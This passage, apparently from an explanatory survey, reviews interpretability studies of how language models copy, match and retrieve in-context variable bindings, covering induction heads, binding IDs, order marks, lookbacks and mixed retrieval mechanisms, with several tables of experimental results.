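In the finished model, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. The last column shows that the head was not yet doing this at this stage. In the smallest of the three models, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at the low point, but 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the finished head's weights into the early model, the score difference moved 35% to 68% of the way to the finished model's.

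Dahiya and Blondin call the harmful heads copying heads, but these heads write directly to the prediction, like the readout of a matching head. The heads probably don't work by simple induction. The prompt ends in "to", and the earlier "to" comes before "the", so a pure induction head would predict "the". Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads by their effect on the answer, not by prefix matching. Their result shows that copying from the prompt can make predictions worse until the model also learns which candidates to reject. In Olsson and colleagues' example, "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict for a similar reason.

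### Matching whole texts in few-shot classification

Few-shot prompts show a model several solved examples before the actual question. A prompt might contain film reviews, each followed by "Label:" and then "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review and "Label:". Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe how a copy-and-match circuit could solve this:

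1. The colon after each review collects a summary of the review.
2. Each label copies the summary from the colon just before it.
3. The final colon attends to labels whose copied summaries resemble its own, and reads them out.

The colon is the same token every time, like the equals sign in "A=1 B=2 A=". A head can still match the right examples because each colon's residual stream contains a different summary.

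Cho and colleagues tested the steps in Llama 3 8B by blocking the attention that each one needs. They used four examples per prompt and averaged over six classification datasets:

| Blocked attention, in all layers | Accuracy | Drop from a similar number of random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 68.6% | – |
| from example texts to their colons | 38.0% | 1.6 points |
| from the new text to its colon | 40.2% | 0.6 points |
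| from each example's colon to its label | 65.1% | 0.2 points |
| from example labels to the final colon | 58.3% | 0.1 points |

Without any examples, the model got 50.7% right. Blocking the last step left accuracy almost eight points higher than that, although it should have brought accuracy down to about the same level. Blocking the copying step lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the circuit dominates and that other paths work alongside it. The figures support a contribution from copying and matching, but "dominates" seems too strong, because the largest drops come from the first step, and almost any method of classification would suffer if the colons couldn't receive information from the texts. One of the other paths runs between colons. At the colon after the fourth example's text, the model has already gathered information from the first three examples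 to predict the fourth label, and it can use the result at the final colon.

The copying step appears to be automatic, since about the same number of heads copied from colon to label when the label was wrong as when it was right. The matching step is less exact, because more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels didn't favour the correct ones.

Much of this descriptive evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied. The ablations in the table were done on the 8B version. Both models date from 2024, so they are well behind the leading models of 2026.

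### Choosing between several matches

An induction head that looks only at the last token can't tell which token comes next when the last one has had several successors. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences where this happens often. They shuffled a few random tokens into several fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated these chunks in random order. The token after c is a in the second chunk and b in the third, so predicting it requires identifying the current chunk. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating groups.

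Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to all successors of the current token. Others, in later layers, came to favour successors from the right kind of chunk as the prompt went on. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed the output of all induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

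This is strong causal evidence that pretrained models need induction heads for such sequences. It doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds, since the ablation removed both.

Saanum and colleagues also looked for the source of the context in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ablated a head in layer 13 that attends one token back and measured the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended to successors of the current token, presumably because other heads still supplied the previous token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. A previous-token head this deep in the network can copy much more than the preceding token, because the residual stream at that token's position already holds information about earlier tokens. Saanum and colleagues tested only this pair of heads.

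### Repeating a sequence and looking up a binding

Most of these experiments test repetition, which is easier than looking up a binding. When a sequence repeats in the same order, the position a head should attend to moves forward by one with every token. With a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens, that position is always 24, 49 or 74 places back, so a head could in principle get a high prefix-matching score from distance alone. A fixed distance doesn't work for lookups, because the variables can be queried in any order.

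A head that continues repeated sequences can handle the simplest lookup prompts. It can complete "A=1 B=2 A=" if it matches the last two tokens, as some heads in Scherlis's replication did. But in "Alice is tall. Bob is friendly. How would you describe Bob?", the answer comes after the prompt's first question mark, so there is no earlier sequence to continue, and the model has to connect Bob to "friendly" in some other way.

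HAPAX provides weak evidence that the two abilities are related. Şahin and colleagues also tested tasks whose answer is in the prompt but doesn't complete a repeated pair. In one, the answer is the first word of each list, so "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" should continue with "pen". HAPAX never penalises or ignores such an answer, because "pen" hasn't followed a colon before. Yet where the two models differed significantly on tasks with answers in the prompt, the HAPAX model did worse in all but one case. Repetition and other kinds of copying may share some heads. The model may instead have become less likely to reuse words in general, since its accuracy at repeating natural text also fell during training. Neither explanation is specific to bindings, because picking the first word of a list doesn't require a variable.

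An example from Saanum and colleagues comes closer. In the text, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, and visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge. The text then mentions the Alamo again and ends in "San". Both "Antonio" and "Francisco" have followed "San" before, so the model has to use the Alamo to choose between them. One of the later induction heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to both cities. But the model may have learned during training that the Alamo is in San Antonio. Using invented sights would rule this out, because only the prompt could connect them to the cities.

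## How pretrained language models retrieve what is bound to an entity

Researchers usually call the variable an entity and its value an attribute. Given "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", a copy-and-match circuit could store a copy of "Alice" at the position of "France" and find Alice's country by matching on the name. A pretrained model could instead give "Alice" and "France" a shared label, such as "first", and match on the label. Both methods give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so researchers have to intervene on the model to find out which one it uses.

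### Finding the heads that fetch a number

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value. Their prompts assigned two-digit numbers to x and y and asked for a sum or a difference.

The model has 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward layers, so nobody can patch every combination of them. Davies and colleagues instead gave each component a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and replaced its output at the last position with

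$$w\,v+(1-w)\,v_{\text{alt}},$$

where $v$ is its output on the current prompt and $v_{\text{alt}}$ its output on a different one. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the weights $w$, with a penalty that kept the number of patched components small. The training had two goals:

- If the other prompt gives x a different number, the answer should change to the other prompt's answer.
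- If the other prompt differs only in having a minus instead of a plus, the answer should stay the same.

A component that only fetches the number for x can meet both goals, but one that holds the finished result fails the second, because the result depends on the operation.

The ten remaining components were nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one later feed-forward layer. On new prompts, patching them gave the intended answer in 84% of cases for the first goal and 82% for the second. Patching worked about as well for multiplication, which wasn't in the training. With only the first goal, the method picked ten feed-forward layers, mostly late ones, and accuracy on the second goal fell to 11%. These figures are based on only the first digit of the answer, so some successes are coincidences. Even without patching, the model gave the intended answer for the first goal 18% of the time.

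This is causal evidence that a few heads bring the number to the last position, as matching heads would. But the search covered only what components write at that position, so it would have missed a copying head that writes at the position of the number. Exchanging numbers also doesn't show how the heads find the right number.

Choosing heads by their attention patterns would have been easier but less reliable. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes five heads in Pythia 1B that looked promising on prompts about who lives in which city. The heads put 30–40% of their attention on the right city, but also 20–34% on the wrong one, and the model did better without them.

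### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested whether models match on a label. They proposed that a model adds a binding ID to the vectors of both halves of a binding. For binding number $k$, the entity $e$ and the attribute $a$ would have the activations

$$f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k),$$

where $f$ depends only on the word and $b$ only on the binding. Their main prompts state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When the question is about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok".

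Their first experiment on LLaMA-30B works like this:

1. Run the model on the statements about Alice and Bob.
2. Run it on the same statements with other names and countries, say Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan.
3. Replace the activations at "France" in every layer with those at "Italy", and keep the activations at the other words of the statements fixed.
4. Ask where Alice lives, and then where Bob lives.

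After a replacement like this, the model favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still gave the right answer for Bob. A plain copy-and-match circuit should have failed, because the position of "Italy" would hold a copy of "Carol", which a search for Alice would not match. If the model uses binding IDs, "France" and "Italy" both carry the label of the first binding, so "Italy" can take the place of "France".

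Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the label is the token's position. LLaMA applies positions inside each attention layer instead of adding them to the residual stream at the start, so they could change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. Swapping the positions of the two names had almost no effect, and swapping those of the countries had a small one. A country moved to a later position became a more likely answer, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy. The experiment shows that the final lookup doesn't depend much on the tokens' current positions, but an earlier layer could still have used word order to write "first" or "second" into the residual stream.

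Next they changed only the labels. They averaged the difference between the activations at the second and the first country over 500 samples, which leaves roughly $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this vector to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their binding IDs. They did the same for the names:

| Labels exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Original answer kept, first person | Original answer kept, second person |
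|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the answers. The third row is further evidence against a plain copy-and-match circuit. In such a circuit, the "Alice" in the statement would no longer matter once a head had copied it to "France", but here its label still affects the answer. The model therefore seems to first match the "Alice" in the question to the earlier "Alice" by name and retrieve its label, then use the label to find the country. Feng and Steinhardt did not trace the heads involved, though they suspect that some heads compare binding IDs.

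Labels from one kind of prompt can work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from the prompts about capitals, using three bindings, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then put in labels from other tasks. Labels from prompts about people and fruit raised accuracy to 80%, and labels from coloured shapes to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels. Labels from prompts that list all the names before all the countries gave 87%, so the method works even when the two halves of a binding aren't next to each other. New labels made by adding and subtracting existing ones also worked, unless two were so close together that the model couldn't distinguish the bindings.

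Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt lists options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review, and the model has to answer with the letter of the right option. They used tulu-13b because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task. They copied in activations from a prompt with the letters exchanged, but only at the end of each option, where the text was the same in both prompts. This switched the model's answer in nearly all cases. The activations there must therefore hold the letter itself, as in an ordinary copy-and-match circuit.

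### Marking entities by order

In these prompts, the first binding always has the first label, so the labels could record the order of the bindings. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such a record in Llama 2 7B. Their prompts describe seven things in seven boxes. One prompt begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ends with "Box Z contains the".

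They collected the activations at the final "Z" over many prompts and looked for the directions along which these varied most. Along one direction in the middle layers, the activations lined up by whether the box had come first, second, third and so on. To see whether the model uses this direction, they pushed the activation of the first box along it in equal steps. In this prompt, where the other boxes hold a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, the answers changed as follows:

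| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

After three steps the answer should have been "coat". The order is a continuous scale rather than a set of separate labels, so a step can fall short of the next item or go past it.

Dai and colleagues also checked that the direction doesn't simply record token position. They put filler phrases of various lengths at the start of the prompt, which moved every box to a later position, but the activation along this direction was almost uncorrelated with the amount of filler.

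But the direction encodes order even when nothing is bound. It was nearly as strong in prompts where the coffee and Box Z are merely scattered around. A model that relies on it would therefore match the first thing with the first box, even when they don't belong together, unless another step corrects this. Such a step seems likely, because when several things shared a box, things and boxes that belonged together still tended to be close along this direction. Dai and colleagues analysed only the activations in the final clause, so their study doesn't show how the model produces this order information.

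*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also reports a small set of directions that represent bindings. Shifting activations along these directions changes the model's answers, even after the sentences are shuffled.

### Looking back twice

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the order marks from the start of a prompt to the answer. They gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In shortened form, a story might read "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee." According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers a question about Carla's cup in these steps:

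1. The names and containers in the story get marks for their order. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. The position of each drink receives copies of the marks for its person and its container. It also holds a mark for the drink's own order.
3. The last position of the prompt receives the marks for Carla and the cup. It finds the drink with the same marks and fetches that drink's order, "second".
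4. The last position then uses "second" to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

They call each of the two searches a lookback.

To test the third step, Prakash and colleagues used a second version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. Bob has the beer in both versions. They replaced the activation at "beer" with the one at "beer" from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". If these positions held copies of the names, the answer should stay the same, because each drink still belongs to the same person. But in layers 33 to 38, the replacement switched the answer to the other drink. The new activation at "beer" marked it as belonging to the second person, so the search for the second person found the beer.

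For the fourth step, they used a story in which Carla comes first and has tea. They patched the activation at the last position from this story into the original one, where the right answer is "coffee". Patching any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the last position must have carried "first", which leads to the beer in the original story. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea", so by then the position held the word itself.

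These two lookbacks are copy-and-match steps that use an order mark instead of the name. Prakash and colleagues note that an induction head copies information about a token only to the next token, while a lookback also copies it to the position from which the model searches. In this respect a lookback resembles the version for "A=1 B=2 A=" with two copying heads, except that both of its copies come from the same name in the story. The model still has to connect the "Carla" in the question with the "Carla" in the story to find out that she was second, and it presumably uses the name to do this.

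The model uses a third lookback when the story says that one person can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story where this is true into one where it isn't. Patching only the sentence about seeing worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This is the pattern expected from a match between the two places, because patching only one makes them disagree.

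The stories always pair the first person with the first container and the first drink, so it's hard to tell whether the model keeps three order marks or one for the whole sentence. They also contain only two people, so "second" always means "last".

Two later papers qualify the account of where bindings are stored. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested how well probes could recover the colours of two entities from the position of one of them. The probes recovered that entity's own colours only slightly better than the other's (by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model), and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models reread a binding from its source when asked about it, which is consistent with a lookback.

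*Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single position can hold information about several entities, including the previous entity. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, by contrast, a position affects the answer only through its own word and label. *Slot Machines* also describes a task that seems to require several bindings at one position. Older models struggled with it, but newer frontier models can do it and may have a better method of binding.

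### Three mechanisms in longer lists

Order marks work less well when there are many bindings. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine order with two other kinds of information. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the last position holds just before the model fetches the answer. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and then asks what Tim loves. The three mechanisms are:

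- **Positional.** The last position holds "fourth", and the model returns what the fourth person loves.
- **Lexical.** It holds "Tim", and the model returns what belongs to Tim.
- **Reflexive.** It holds a pointer to "tea", and the model returns "tea" if the word is in the prompt.

All three lead to "tea", so an ordinary prompt can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt, in which Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the activation at its last position into the first prompt:

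| What the patch carries | Content | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| place in the list | second | jam |
| name in the question | Ann | ale |
| pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| nothing relevant | – | tea |

They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups of three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. The positional mechanism controlled the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers fitted none of the three mechanisms but came from groups close to the place the patch indicated. The order mark seems to become less precise in the middle, so the model can place a group around tenth but not exactly tenth.

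Which mechanism makes up for this depends on the answer's position in its group. The model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism if the answer is the last item, on the reflexive mechanism instead if it is the first, and uses both if it is the middle item.

The causal mask explains the difference. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", so the ordinary copy-and-match circuit can find "tea" by searching for "Tim". For "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", but the position of "Tim" can't hold a copy of "tea" because "tea" comes later. The reflexive mechanism therefore adds an extra search to copy-and-match. The position of "tea" receives a pointer to "Tim". The "tea" in the question attends to the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer, which the last position uses to find "Tim".

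If the position of "tea" already held the word "Tim", the model could have copied the answer directly from there. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer didn't appear in the first. Patching the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model output that answer, but patching the next layer did. The earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer to the answer, which the model still had to look up.

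Blocking attention gives further evidence for the two routes. In layers 8 to 12, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. This lowered accuracy to 6% when the answer was the first item. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they stopped the queried word from attending to any listed item in any layer. The lexical mechanism uses only the word in the question, so it doesn't depend on the blocked connections.

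The positional mechanism differs most from the original circuit. It matches on a place in the list instead of a word, so the position of the answer doesn't need a copy of the name. It resembles the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where one head copies a position and a later head attends to the token after it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of group $i$:

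$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width depends on the place in the list, and each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single group's score. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the bell curve gives groups 9, 10 and 11 scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9. After a softmax over these three, group 10 has a probability of 36%. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to group 10's score, its probability rises to 92%.

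They fitted the weights to Gemma's answers after patching, averaged over 150 prompts for each combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 on combinations they hadn't used for fitting:

| Version of the formula | Answer is first item | Answer is middle item | Answer is last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
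| without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare their score of 0.95 with the 0.44 average for exact position, which they call the prevailing view. This comparison understates the older account, because position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84 when it is treated as approximate. The other two mechanisms still add a lot, especially when the answer is the first or last item. Because the formula describes averages, it can't show whether the model blends the mechanisms on each prompt or uses different ones on different prompts.

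The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only two of the ten tasks were tested on all nine models, one of them with a single type of question. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten tasks, which ranged from people and drinks to entries in Python dictionaries. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models.

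The reliability of the positional mechanism depends more on the number of bindings than on the length of the prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of the longest, the mechanism was still more reliable in the lists with fewer bindings. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, Gemma's order marks almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism was weaker too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

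It also explains how the earlier studies could find order marks so dominant. Both Feng and Steinhardt and Prakash et al. worked with two or three bindings, so at most one binding was in the middle, where order marks blur.

The balance may also depend on the model's architecture. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined changes with the type of positional encoding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that the information identifying a binding is in both the query and key vectors in a Gemma model, but mainly in the key vectors in a Llama model with three billion parameters. However, the Llama model may be too weak at the task for a fair comparison.

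### Objects in pictures

To answer questions about an image, a vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn the image into a series of vectors, which a language model reads together with the text. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models also use order marks. They showed Qwen2-VL 7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another.

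Suppose the right answer is the red square on the left. Cui and colleagues patched the last position with its activation from a different image and question, where the answer was a black square in third place. Patching at layers up to 19 left the answer red. Patching at layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, the colour of the third square in the original image, and patching from layer 23 on changed it to black. As in the story about beer and coffee, the model first determines a position and then retrieves what is there.

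The order marks come mainly from the vision encoder. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder's output to tell whether a vector belonged to the first, second or third object, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Background vectors consistently reflected the nearest object's place in the order, so the image divided into strips. The language model adds its own order marks at the objects' positions, but these matter mostly when the encoder's information is damaged or missing.

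In text, attention has to combine words from different positions before the model can match them. An image vector can already contain both a colour and a place when the language model receives it, which makes the copying step partly unnecessary. The matching step works much as it does for text.

Cui and colleagues found similar behaviour in five models from three families. They also strengthened the encoder's order information for photographs of everyday scenes, which corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations. The models can therefore use this information, but it is sometimes too weak for them to answer correctly.

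### Matching on the role in a pattern

The label that a model matches on can also stand for a token's role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. In the ABA pattern, the model should complete "sun map" with "sun" after seeing "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen". In the ABB pattern, the last two words are the same. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly, although the words were random.

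Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, connect the third word of each example to the earlier word that is the same. They write down the role of that word, A or B, instead of the word itself.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, read these roles from the examples and predict which role comes next.
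3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

To separate roles from words, they compared prompts such as "cat dog cat … sun map" and "dog cat cat … map sun". The third word is "cat" in both, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. The right answer is "sun" in both. When they patched the outputs of the first two kinds of head from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "map". Role B belongs to "map" in the first prompt, so those outputs carried the role rather than the answer, which is the same in both prompts.

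Ablation showed that the model needs all three kinds of heads. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all heads in the model.

The first kind of head compares words, as an induction head does, but its value vectors mainly carry a position within the example. Chen and Zou's construction for patterns such as "aab" begins in the same way, with each letter attending to its own repetitions and collecting their positions. In the pretrained models, the symbolic induction heads then continue a pattern of roles, a step that looking up a single binding doesn't require. Finally, the retrieval heads match on the role and read out the word. The whole process is therefore longer than a single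 lookup and uses matching more than once.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly not standard induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix matching on repeated random tokens, but 0.82 with scores for function-vector heads, which specify the task for later layers.

"Symbol" may be too strong a term for what these heads represent. Their outputs still contained some information about the specific words, and Yang and colleagues describe the computation as approximate. The examples also always have three words, so "role A" could mean "the first word of the example", just as Li and Webb's labels for the first and second pair could mean fixed positions. Prompts in which the same role appears at different positions would help to distinguish role from position.
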